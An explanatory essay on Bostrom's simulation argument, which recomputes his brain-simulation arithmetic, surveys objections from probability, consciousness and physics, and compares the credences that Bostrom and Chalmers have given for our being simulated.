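# How likely is it that we live in a computer simulation, and what follows for existential risk

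## The simulation argument and its arithmetic

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we see and our own minds run on a computer that some other civilisation built. It resembles older puzzles, such as Descartes' demon or the brain in a vat, which philosophers use to test what anyone can know. But the modern discussion starts from forecasts about computers and asks how probable the hypothesis is. The hypothesis bears on existential risk (the risk of something that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential) because whoever runs a simulation could presumably stop it.

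Most of this discussion goes back to one short paper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, imagined a civilisation at a "posthuman" stage, when it has most of the technology that physical law allows. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, which reproduce the whole mental history of a people like us, with conscious inhabitants. Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

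1. Almost all civilisations at our level of development die out before they reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Only the third proposition supports the simulation hypothesis, and the argument does not establish which of the three is true. A person can therefore accept the argument in full and still have a low credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1) in the hypothesis. Bostrom himself held this position. When a critic took the argument for a proof that we are in a simulation, he replied in *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) that we are "probably not simulated". According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025), people often say that they accept the argument and that it is obvious which proposition is true,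 but they pick different ones.

The argument implies that someone who thinks our descendants have a fair chance of running great numbers of ancestor-simulations cannot also be confident that we live outside one.

### What a computer would have to do

The argument's one assumption from the philosophy of mind is substrate-independence, the view that a computer running the right processes would be conscious whatever it is made of. Bostrom does not defend this assumption, but he uses a weak version of it. It has to be true, but not necessarily true, and it can hold even if some programs that behave like humans or pass the Turing test have no experiences. It requires only that a computer would have experiences if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. (The Bostrom (2001) draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, required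 only neuron-level detail.) Chemicals smaller than a synapse, such as neurotransmitters and growth factors, clearly matter to thought, but the argument assumes that they affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computation.

Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate one human brain. The first, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is based on the circuitry in the retina that sharpens contrast, whose function engineers had already reproduced in silicon. It gives about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. The second multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire, which gives 10^16 to 10^17. More recent work falls within that range. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to match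 the brain's performance at tasks. His estimate does not address consciousness.

Existing hardware has passed these figures. The fastest machine in the November 2026 ranking of supercomputers, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at about 2.2 × 10^18 calculations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about twenty times Bostrom's upper figure for a brain. Simulating a mind would also require the right program and a detailed enough map of a brain, and nobody has either.

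Bostrom concludes that most of the computation would go to simulating brains, because the surroundings need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. Simulating the universe down to its particles is infeasible without radically new physics, but the simulators can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant galaxies in highly compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when someone looks. They may have to simulate computers down to single logic elements, because users can check the results. If an inhabitant does notice an anomaly, the simulators can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

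In a footnote, Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate all of human history by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which is wrong. The first three factors make 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, so the total should be 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations, 15 times more.

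The error was already in the 2001 draft, which put only 3 million seconds in a year and gave a total of 10^32 to 10^35, about ten times too low for its own factors. Bostrom later corrected the seconds and raised the total tenfold to match, so it remained about ten times too low. The error also appears in the journal's printed text, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003).

Whether the error matters depends on how the computation required compares with the computing power that a posthuman civilisation would have. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, and a rough estimate by Robert Bradbury of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Both assume only mechanisms that are already understood. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a far higher theoretical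 limit of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a single kilogram of matter. The corrected figures for the planet-sized machine are as follows.

| Operations per second for one brain | All human mental history, as printed | The same, recomputed | Time on a planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^33 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 15 billionths of a second |
| 10^17 | 10^36 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 15 millionths of a second |

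Bostrom writes that a single such computer could run an ancestor-simulation by using less than a millionth of its power for one second, but at the upper brain figure the true share is fifteen millionths. This error doesn't affect the argument, because the machine could still simulate about 67,000 complete human histories every second, or some two trillion in a year, and a posthuman civilisation might own a great many such machines. The error is about one order of magnitude, and Bostrom allowed for errors of several.

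LineShine would need about 200 million years to run one ancestor-simulation at the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, and 200 billion years at the upper estimate. But the argument doesn't depend on when the posthuman stage arrives, and it works equally well if that stage is hundreds of thousands of years away.

### The fraction of observers in simulations

The next step is to count people. Bostrom uses three quantities:

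- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the means to run many.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each civilisation then contributes H unsimulated people. An ancestor-simulation replays one such history, so it adds another H people, simulated ones. The average number of simulations per civilisation, counting those that die out and those that lose interest, is f_P·f_I·N_I. The simulated fraction f_sim, the share of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations, is therefore

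f_sim = f_P·f_I·N_I·H / (f_P·f_I·N_I·H + H)

and since H appears in every term, it cancels:

f_sim = f_P·f_I·N_I / (f_P·f_I·N_I + 1)

Bostrom gives the formula without this reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs it in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book on virtual worlds, and identifies its assumptions, including that everyone with human-type experiences is either an unsimulated person living before the posthuman stage or an inhabitant of an ancestor-simulation. H cancels only if civilisations that go on to run simulations did not have vastly smaller populations beforehand than the others. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) found and repaired this gap in the original argument.

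Suppose there are 10,000 civilisations at our level and only 1% survive to the posthuman stage. Of those 100, suppose only one is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and it runs a million. There are then 10,000 unsimulated histories and 1,000,000 simulated ones, or 100 simulated histories for every unsimulated one. In the formula, 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f_sim = 100/101, or about 99%. Nearly everyone in this example lives in a simulation, even though few civilisations survive and few of the survivors are interested in running simulations.

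The three propositions follow from the same formula when N_I is very large. Suppose that N_I is a trillion, the number of simulations one planet-sized computer could run in about six months at the upper brain figure. For f_sim to be at or below 99%, f_P·f_I·N_I must be no more than 99, so f_P·f_I must be no more than about one in ten billion. At least one of the two fractions must then be no more than about one in 100,000. Either hardly any civilisations survive, which is the first proposition, or hardly any survivors are interested in running simulations, which is the second. If neither is true, f_sim is above 99%, which is the third. With a larger N_I, survival or interest would have to be even rarer to keep f_sim at or below 99%.

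### From a fraction to a credence

To get from this count of observers to a belief about ourselves, Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing you know makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, then your credence that you live in a simulation should be x. In symbols, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

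Bostrom compares being in a simulation to carrying a particular sequence in one's "junk" DNA. Suppose that x% of the population carry the sequence, and that it has no noticeable effect and correlates with no observable trait. Until you have your DNA tested, it is rational to have a credence of x% that you carry it. This holds even though carriers have different lives and thoughts, as long as those differences don't indicate who has the sequence.

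He supports this with a hypothetical bet. Suppose nearly everyone lives in a simulation, everyone knows this, and each person must bet on whether they are in one. If they all follow the principle and bet that they are, nearly all of them win. The FAQ gives the same answer to people who suggest that we may have come early, before anyone has built the simulations. That is possible, but if everyone with experiences like ours guessed that they had come early, almost everyone would be wrong.

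Bostrom's indifference principle applies only to the question of which observer you are. It does not imply equal credence in the three propositions, or in any other theories about the world. More general principles of indifference, which spread belief evenly over any set of hypotheses when we lack evidence, run into Bertrand's paradox, in which the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) describes the type of principle Bostrom uses as relatively uncontroversial among philosophers who work on such questions, though it has critics.

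The bland principle is also weaker than the premise of the Doomsday argument, with which people often confuse it, so one can reject the Doomsday argument and keep the principle. According to the Doomsday argument, the human population will probably never become enormous, because if it did, our place in the sequence of human births would be surprisingly early. This requires you to reason as if you were a random draw from all the people who will ever live, even though you know you live in the early twenty-first century. The bland principle applies only while you have no information about which group you belong to, just as the x% no longer applies to someone who has seen the result of the DNA test.

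The principle also explains how someone can accept Bostrom's argument and still have an intermediate credence that we are in a simulation. The argument supports a high credence that at least one of the three propositions is true, and a high credence that we are in a simulation conditional on the first two being false. Someone unsure whether the first two are false will end up in between. Bostrom's abstract words the third proposition as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", which can suggest that anyone who accepts the argument must either affirm one of the first two propositions or be nearly sure that we are in a simulation. Chalmers points out that this does not strictly follow. His general rule is that one's credence in being simulated should equal the *expected* fraction of humanlike beings who are simulated, which is the average of the possible fractions weighted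 by how likely one thinks each is.

A person whose credence is 20% might give 45% to early extinction, 35% to lack of interest, and 20% to the third proposition. Almost nobody is simulated in the first two cases and almost everybody is in the third, so her expected fraction is 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.20. She still thinks it very unlikely that a fifth of all observers live in simulations, and the formula supports this. An actual fifth would mean one simulated person for every four unsimulated, so f_P·f_I·N_I would have to be about 1/4. If that product were a hundred times larger, f_sim would be 96%, and if it were a hundred times smaller, f_sim would be 0.25%. With N_I in the trillions and the other two quantities unknown, f_sim would fall between these values only by coincidence.

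The difference affects how she should respond to new evidence. If she learned that civilisations like ours usually survive to the posthuman stage, she would have to reassign the 45%. Dividing it between the other two possibilities in proportion to their current probabilities would raise her credence in being simulated to 20/55, or about 36%. If she learned that some hazard destroys practically every civilisation before that stage, her credence in being simulated would drop towards zero. Neither discovery would change the credence of someone who already knew that exactly one observer in five lives in a simulation.

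## Objections from probability theory, consciousness and physics

### The indifference principle

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), the philosopher Brian Weatherson attacks the bland indifference principle, which the simulation argument uses to move from a count of observers to a belief about ourselves. He is willing to grant that simulated people will vastly outnumber humans, but he denies that we would then have to think we are probably simulated.

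Weatherson imagines a perfectly rational person, Rat, who knows that more than 90% of humanlike beings are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and almost nobody else has ever had that exact experience. Weatherson coins the word "suman" for anyone who is a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Because the experience is so rare, the sumans are almost the same group as the simulated people, and make up more than 85% of the population. Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. If she matches both credences to the population shares, she must give at least 75% credence to being both. But nobody who is both has had the experience, and Rat knows that she has, so she can't be both.

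The natural repair is to apply the principle only where a person has no relevant evidence. Weatherson answers that no formal test shows "simulated" to be a legitimate property and "suman" a contrived one, since each can be defined in terms of the other. Bostrom therefore needs a further premise, that all of Rat's evidence is independent of whether she is simulated. Having no reason to think the evidence favours one side does not establish that premise, and on some theories the evidence does favour one side. If seeing a dagger gives you evidence that partly consists of the dagger, then a simulated person who seems to see one has different evidence, even if the experience feels the same.

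In his 2005 reply, Bostrom says that Weatherson misread the principle and did not answer the arguments for it. One of those arguments is that if everyone with our experiences were simulated, we could deduce that we are too. It would be odd for our credence to stay near zero if 99.9% of them were simulated, then jump to 1 at 100%. According to Thomas, Bostrom also argues that people who know illusions are everywhere can't take their own perceptions at face value.

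Weatherson's "suman" argument works equally well against Bostrom's example of junk DNA, where hardly anyone would give up the x% answer. But geneticists can check that carriers and non-carriers don't differ in any way a person would notice, whereas nobody has compared simulated people with unsimulated ones. The only substitute for that comparison is the definition of an ancestor-simulation, whose builders set out to reproduce experiences like ours. That substitute is reasonable if evidence consists only of experiences, but not if it also includes real objects such as daggers.

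Weatherson's conclusion is also permissive, in that a person who is confident of being human breaks no rule of reasoning. If someone with a 20% credence in being simulated gives that theory of evidence a 25% chance of being true, and would drop the simulation hypothesis if the theory were true, their credence falls to 15%.

### Unequal populations

Bostrom and Kulczycki found a mathematical mistake in the original argument. Suppose 100 civilisations each have a billion people before becoming posthuman, and each then runs 1,000 ancestor-simulations. One other civilisation dies out after 100 million billion people have lived in it. Nearly all the civilisations become posthuman and all of those run simulations, so the original formula gives a simulated fraction of 99.9%. The true fraction is about 0.1%, because the failed civilisation had a thousand times as many people as all the simulations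 combined. All three of Bostrom's propositions are false in this example.

One patch assumes that civilisations which never run many simulations don't have astronomically larger populations, on average, than those that do. The argument still works if their populations are a million times larger. At that ratio, if each simulating civilisation runs a trillion simulations, the simulated fraction of people can stay below 99% only if there are at least about 10,000 non-simulating civilisations for every simulating one. Almost all civilisations would then go extinct early or lack interest in running simulations, which are the argument's other two possibilities. If simulating civilisations have had about 100 billion people each, the assumption fails only if the others have had more than 100 million billion on average. With 20 billion people alive at a time, a civilisation would need about 100 million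 years to reach that total, without going extinct or reaching technological maturity.

The other patch avoids using total populations by ranking people by how close their births were to the invention of the first 1 MHz processor. Each history that reaches that invention has exactly one person with rank one billion, however many people live in it. Someone who knows her rank can therefore compare herself with people of the same rank in other histories, most of which are simulated if the first two propositions are false. Either patch is enough to repair the argument, so the mistake gives no reason to change one's credence.

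### Kipping's ceiling of 50%

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects to people who count simulations and forget that there may never be any. He merges Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs such simulations, whether from inability or from choice. The rival hypothesis is that somebody does, and that there are N simulated realities and one base reality. He gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. Our existence as thinking beings is certain on both, so it doesn't shift the odds, and averaging over the two gives

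P(we are simulated) = ½ × 0 + ½ × N/(N + 1)

With one simulation the result is 25%, with a thousand it is 49.95%, and no number of simulations brings it to 50%. (A sentence in Kipping's discussion attaches the "less than 50%" to base reality, but the equations attach it to being simulated.)

The ceiling is the prior probability that somebody runs simulations, so if that prior is q instead of one half, the answer approaches q. Kipping defends the even split as the standard choice for someone with no preference, and adds that one could call it too generous because the simulation hypothesis is more complex. But what counts as "no preference" depends on how one divides the possibilities. Giving each of Bostrom's three propositions equal probability, instead of merging two of them, lowers the ceiling to a third. Kipping's calculation shows the error in going straight from "simulations would be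 numerous" to "we are almost certainly in one", but it shouldn't change the estimate of anyone who has already considered how likely the first two propositions are.

Kipping also argues that if we began to run such simulations ourselves, we would rule out the hypothesis that nobody does. The probability that we are unsimulated would then become λ/N, where λ is the number of simulations that each simulating civilisation runs. This probability is close to zero for a deep stack of simulations within simulations.

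Thomas disputes the general lesson. Suppose an unsimulated civilisation runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and those run none. About 99% of worlds then contain no simulations, so finding that ours contains some is evidence that we are near the top. Kipping's formula still gives us only about a 1% chance of being unsimulated in this case, because the finding also rules out the no-simulations hypothesis. But if simulated worlds never run simulations of their own, N equals λ and the formula gives 1, so running simulations would prove that we are not in one. Bostrom expects most simulated civilisations to run no simulations, because their simulators would step in before they used too much computing power.

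### Trusting our physics from inside a simulation

Estimates of future computing power rely on physics as we observe it. If we are simulated, those observations may not be evidence about the world containing the computer that runs the simulation. Birch, in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, builds on this worry to argue that Bostrom is inconsistent. Bostrom has to assume that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation but lack evidence for any claim that would settle whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have physical hands. Yet our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about those limits. Birch concludes that we do have evidence about our hands, and that Bostrom's argument fails.

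Bostrom answers this type of objection by arguing that the three-way conclusion holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound, and the original reasoning shows that at least one of the three propositions is probably true.

In a LessWrong discussion of his paper, Birch replied that one can't assume the evidence is sound and then reason as before, because sound evidence is a sign of being unsimulated. A commenter, Benja, had found an error in the paper's version of this point. Suppose all you know is that *if* you are unsimulated, a fraction x of people are simulated. Either the fraction is x, and your credence that you are simulated should be x, or it isn't, and you must be simulated. Your overall credence should therefore be a weighted average of x and 1, which is at least x. Birch admitted the error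 and restated the principle to include the soundness of the evidence, but Benja answered that this left the paper's own proof against him intact.

Bostrom's second conditional protects the three-way conclusion, but it can't raise the probability that we are simulated, since it begins by supposing that we are not. A version that can do so compares whole worlds without first trusting one picture of ours. Suppose a world contains one original twenty-first century and a thousand simulated ones, and consider some detail in front of you, such as the crack in a particular cup. Before you had any evidence, that cup was no more likely to turn up in the original than in any given copy. You should therefore give each of the thousand worlds where your cup is in a copy about as much credence as the world where it is in the original. This reasoning treats hands, cups and physics alike, without doubting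 some and trusting others.

But it proves less than people often conclude from the argument. Like Bostrom's original argument, it leaves room to doubt that simulations of people like us are numerous, and it doesn't show that, if our physics is misleading, a simulation is the most likely reason. Birch's objection therefore has little effect on a credence reached by weighing the three propositions, but a much greater effect on one reached by assuming that our computing forecasts describe the world outside.

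### Thomas's argument from expectation

Thomas tries to draw a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. He asks what we should expect *if we are unsimulated*, so that our physics does describe the ground level. Suppose that in that case there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 100 to 1. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds of being simulated are then at least 10 to 1.

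The proof compares three possibilities: no simulations exist, simulations exist and we are unsimulated, or simulations exist and we are simulated. By assumption, the first is nine times as likely as the second. By the indifference principle, the third is 100 times as likely as the second. Their relative weights are therefore 9, 1 and 100.

A person can accept the indifference principle and still resist the conclusion by applying the 90% and 10% probabilities to the world as a whole, rather than to the case where we are unsimulated. The 10% then has to cover both possibilities in which simulations exist.

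| Possibility | Forecast applied on condition that we are unsimulated (Thomas) | Forecast applied overall |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 8.2% | 90% |
| Simulations exist, we are unsimulated | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Simulations exist, we are simulated | 90.9% | 9.9% |

Both columns respect the 100 to 1 ratio, so the indifference principle doesn't favor either. Thomas argues for the left-hand column on the grounds that our evidence bears on the ground level only if we live there. But then almost no evidence against simulations could ever be strong enough to make it unlikely that we are simulated. If simulated people might outnumber the rest by a trillion to one, a one-in-a-billion chance that our descendants run the simulations makes the odds a thousand to one that we are simulated. Even an enforced worldwide ban on simulations and an approaching asteroid would hardly change those odds.

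The right-hand column also has a drawback. It implies that if we are unsimulated, the chance that simulations like ours ever exist is about 0.1%, though nothing in our physics or politics suggests so low a figure. Still, the indifference principle was a reason to doubt that there are many simulations and we are outside them, and Thomas's method leaves that combination's share of the unsimulated cases unchanged. Someone who initially gave a 10% chance to a world full of simulations has more reason to lower that share than to become 91% sure of being simulated.

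Thomas also points out a tension in his choice of comparison class, the people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. A class narrow enough to reflect all our evidence may contain no simulated people, while a wider one may leave out evidence that counts. His example is the belief that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Most simulated worlds won't be, because faking the empty parts takes less computing power than simulating them. As in Weatherson's dagger example, if we really know this about our universe, and not just that it looks that way, then we have evidence that we are not simulated.

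All these calculations depend on how likely simulations are, and Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that this probability should be set low. A posthuman civilisation might itself be simulated, and running simulations might provoke its own shutdown, so it has a reason to abstain. If civilisations abstained for this reason, Bostrom's second proposition would be true. Bostrom replies that nearly all of them would have to abstain. If one civilisation in a million took the risk and ran a trillion simulations, there would still be a million simulated histories for every posthuman civilisation. Harris gives a reason to believe the second proposition somewhat more, but most civilisations could have this motive without all of them acting on it.

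### If simulated brains are not conscious

If a computer running a perfect copy of a brain's processes would feel nothing, an ancestor-simulation would contain no conscious beings, and anyone who has experiences could rule out being in one. So a credence that we live in a simulation, if it assumes substrate-independence (the view that such a computer would be conscious), has to be multiplied by one's credence in that view. A 20% credence falls to 18% for someone who is 90% sure that the computer would be conscious, and to 6% for someone who gives it a 30% chance. The second drop is bigger than most of the objections from probability justify. Philosophers still disagree about substrate-independence, and Chalmers (2024) answers Peter Godfrey-Smith's doubts about it.

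In 2025 Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad published a survey of 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The respondents' median probability that digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience) are possible in principle was 90%. People who study digital minds probably find them more plausible than other philosophers and scientists do. More importantly, the 90% concerns only one premise of the argument. Someone certain that digital minds are possible could still think it very unlikely that we are simulated, because they might doubt that anyone will build minds like ours, build them in large numbers, or place them in a simulated past.

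The philosopher Barry Dainton argues, in a paper that Bostrom lists among the responses to his own, that we might be living simulated lives even if computers can't sustain consciousness. Something else would then have to produce the experience, such as biological brains connected to a simulated world. But each brain would need its own matter and upkeep, so it would be much harder to produce the trillions of easily made copies that the original argument relies on.

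### Energy, lattices and quantum systems

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that it is "(nearly) impossible" that we live in a simulation. He uses the minimum energy physically needed to store and process information to assess three cases: simulating the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at the lowest resolution that fits observations of high-energy neutrinos. He finds that the energy or power required is impossible or astronomically large in every case, and concludes that no universe with our physics could be simulating this one.

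Bostrom replies that a simulation only has to look real to its inhabitants, and that Vazza misses the point by requiring a comprehensive one. This is a little unfair, because Vazza's smallest case leaves out everything beyond the Earth and simulates the Earth at reduced resolution. But even in that case he computes the whole planet finely enough for neutrinos to pass through it correctly, whereas a simulator interested in people could invent the reading on the detector. Bostrom's own estimate covers little besides human brains. Even with its arithmetic corrected, the computation required is well within what a planet-sized computer could do under known physics, so Vazza's limits don't rule it out.

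Bostrom adds that the computer might be in a universe whose physics allows far more powerful machines, and Vazza also makes an exception for universes with very different properties. This defence is weaker because it keeps a detailed simulation possible by giving up our only evidence about how many simulations there are.

Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed a test of the simulation hypothesis in 2014. Physicists simulate the forces inside atomic nuclei on a grid of points, and a universe computed on a simple cubic grid would differ slightly from one direction to another. The highest-energy cosmic rays should then arrive unevenly, in a pattern that follows the grid. The observed cut-off in cosmic-ray energies already implies that any such grid has a spacing below roughly 10^-27 metres. Finding the pattern would be striking evidence for the hypothesis. Not finding it would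 rule out only crude grids, and Bostrom notes that physicists already use improved methods that remove such artefacts. He also thinks a uniform grid over the whole observable universe would be absurdly wasteful.

In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that there is a fundamental obstacle to simulating certain quantum systems related to the quantum Hall effect with quantum Monte Carlo, a standard classical method. Some news reports presented this as proof that we are not in a simulation, but the result concerns only one family of methods on classical computers. Simulators could use quantum computers, or generate plausible measurements without simulating the underlying physics.

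In 2025, Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues argued in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that the universe can't be a simulation. They reason from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results that no algorithm can capture all of physical reality, while every simulation is an algorithm. But a computer can run a system without being able to answer every question about it. A laptop can run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, although no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that nature does things no algorithm can reproduce. Even then, it would rule out only an exact copy of nature, not a convincing imitation.

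These results should not lower one's credence in being simulated by much, because each rules out a kind of simulation that the argument does not require. Physical evidence could do more if it bore on the first two propositions. A proof that no feasible machine can run a human brain's computation with a reasonable amount of resources would count heavily against the hypothesis, unless one gives up the assumption that the simulators' physics resembles ours. As an example of evidence for the hypothesis, Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of you with a message that you live in a simulation. Without something like that, he doubts that any simple experiment could settle the question, since simulators able to build such a world could also fake the result.

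## What Bostrom, Chalmers and others have said the probability is

The figures people cite for the probability that we live in a simulation are personal credences or calculations that start from one, because neither counting observers nor testing physics yields a probability. Kipping's result of just under 50% is one such calculation. In 2007 Bostrom gave a newspaper a figure that has often been repeated, 20%. He called it a gut feeling at the time, and he no longer offers a number.

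### Bostrom's answers since 2003

Bostrom closed his 2003 paper with advice on how to divide credence among its three propositions (early extinction, lack of interest in ancestor-simulations, and nearly everyone like us being simulated). His 20% estimate that we live in a simulation comes from Tierney's 2007 New York Times column, *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy’s Couch*. The physicist Sean Carroll asked him about the question again in 2020, in the Mindscape podcast episode *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*. Most recently, Max Raskin discussed it with him in *Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2026).

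| Date | Where | What Bostrom said | How he qualified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Conclusion of the original paper | Divide credence "roughly evenly" among the three propositions | A response to "our current ignorance" |
| 14 August 2007 | Tierney's column | "there's a 20 percent chance we're living in a computer simulation" | "My gut feeling, and it's nothing more than that" |
| 2009 | Reply to a critic in the journal *Analysis* | "we are probably not simulated" | The argument doesn't show which proposition is true |
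| 2020 | Mindscape | "I tend to punt on that question" | Each proposition should get some non-trivial probability |
| 2025 | FAQ on his website | A "substantial probability" | He tends not to give a number, partly to avoid false precision |
| 2026 | Raskin's interview | No figure | Prominent people have slightly more reason to believe it |

Taken literally, the 2003 advice implies a credence of about a third. But Bostrom told Carroll that the three propositions need not get exactly a third each, and that someone might think one of them deserves most of the credence. Deciding whether one does would take evidence or speculation from outside the original argument. His 2007 figure of 20% therefore need not reflect anything he had learned since 2003. Tierney reports that Bostrom didn't claim to know which proposition was most likely and thought he couldn't rule out any of them.

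The critic Bostrom corrected in 2009 was the philosopher Anthony Brueckner. Bostrom added that he also didn't believe simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. The misreading is still common. Carroll opened the 2020 episode by describing the argument as the idea that we are more likely than not to be simulated. When he later asked whether Bostrom would say that we probably are, Bostrom declined to answer.

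Bostrom's wording in 2025 is looser than in 2009. He may not have changed his mind, since a credence of 20% or 33% would count as "substantial" and would also mean that we are probably not simulated. But "substantial" could also describe 60%, and in the FAQ he doesn't repeat the "probably not". Quoting 20% as his present estimate relies on an informal remark from 2007 and implies a precision he has since declined to claim.

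### Whether famous people have more reason to believe it

In the FAQ, Bostrom takes up the question "What if one is Elon Musk?" He imagines an extremely influential person who is astonished to be that person and wants a better explanation than luck. Simulators might take more interest in such people than in others, and might run partial simulations in which only a few key figures are conscious and everyone else is a simplified imitation. Famous people would then have an outsized share of all human experiences, which would give them an extra reason to suspect that they are simulated.

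The appeal to astonishment is weak, because somebody had to be Elon Musk, and whoever it was could have felt the same surprise. Bostrom himself calls this type of reasoning murky. But his indifference principle alone leads to a similar result. Suppose nobody runs full ancestor-simulations, but for every unsimulated history of 100 billion people there are a thousand partial simulations, each simulating only the same thousand famous people. Then only about one person in 100,000 is simulated, but 99.9% of the famous people are.

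The size of this effect depends on how likely such a world is. If someone gives 20% to the usual hypothesis and another 2% to this one, their credence in being simulated should be about 20% if they are an ordinary person and about 22% if they are famous. That fits what Bostrom told Raskin, who had asked whether his own good fortune made a simulation seem more likely. Bostrom said it did to some degree, for anyone in a position that simulators would copy unusually often, but "I don't think it's a huge effect". He added that having published the simulation argument might make a person slightly more interesting to simulate.

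In 2003 Bostrom was already cautious about partial simulations. He wasn't sure whether something could behave exactly like a human without having experiences, or how much computing power simulators would save by leaving most people unconscious. He also calculated that most simulated people would live in one-person simulations only if there were about 100 billion times as many of them as full ones.

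### How Chalmers reaches "at least 25 percent"

According to Bostrom's website, as archived in December 2008, Chalmers also gave a figure of 20% in an interview on the discussion site Bloggingheads on 22 May 2007, twelve weeks before Tierney's column. In his book *Reality+* (2022), his estimate was "at least 25 percent or so" (p. 100, quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Simulation Scenarios*, 2024).

The estimate depends on what Chalmers calls sim blockers. A sim blocker is anything that would keep humanlike beings, meaning those with roughly our sorts of conscious experience, from being far more numerous in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, names six:

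- Unsimulated civilisations die out before they can make simulations.
- They choose not to make any.
- Intelligent simulated beings are impossible.
- Conscious simulated beings are impossible.
- Simulators avoid creating conscious beings.
- Simulations take too much computing power.

If there are no sim blockers, he argues, most humanlike beings are simulated, and so we probably are too.

The first two possibilities correspond to Bostrom's first two propositions. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers adds two more. Unsimulated humanlike beings might become very numerous, for example if posthumans build robots with experiences like ours or re-enact human history with living people on other planets. Or we might be the only humanlike civilisation in the galaxy and never make any simulations. Chalmers considers this last possibility more plausible at the outset than Bostrom's propositions,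 because it depends on what one civilisation does, while they require nearly all civilisations to turn out the same way.

He explained the 25% in the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), a podcast episode released in the week the book came out. First, simulations of people like us might be impossible, perhaps because no computer can reproduce our physics or our consciousness. He is more than 50% confident that they are possible. Second, they might be possible and yet hardly anyone might make them. Here too he leans the other way, with a credence "over 50%" that many would exist, because it takes only some civilisations that each make a great number. Multiplying the two gives

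P(we are simulated) ≥ P(possible) × P(many are made, if possible) ≥ 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Chalmers also assumes that the two factors are roughly independent, but he doesn't need to, because his second figure is already conditional on simulations being possible. His estimate relies on the step from "most humanlike beings are simulated" to "we probably are", and he doesn't lower it to allow for doubt about that step. Someone who gives weight to Weatherson's objection to the step should reach a slightly lower probability.

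Chalmers's figure is at least 25%, because both of its inputs are lower bounds of 50%. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, reports it as "about 25%", omitting the "at least". If each input were 60%, the result would be 36%, and at 71% each it would pass one half. Chalmers didn't say how far above 50% he would go, and he warned that "there's a lot of room for the numbers to go wrong".

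He was equally guarded with the magazine *Philosophy Now*. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, quotes him as saying he wouldn't call it "likely" that we are in a simulation, though he speculates that there is "at least a 25% chance". He uses the number to argue that the hypothesis is too probable to rule out, and 25% supports that argument as well as 60% would.

### Why the two philosophers' numbers are hard to compare

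Bostrom's three propositions are about ancestor-simulations, while Chalmers counts humanlike beings in simulations of any type, including those made by people with no interest in their own past. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) suggests that scientists might simulate many universes with different laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. If some of those universes contained people like us, we could be living in one even if Bostrom's second proposition were true and almost nobody wanted to run ancestor-simulations.

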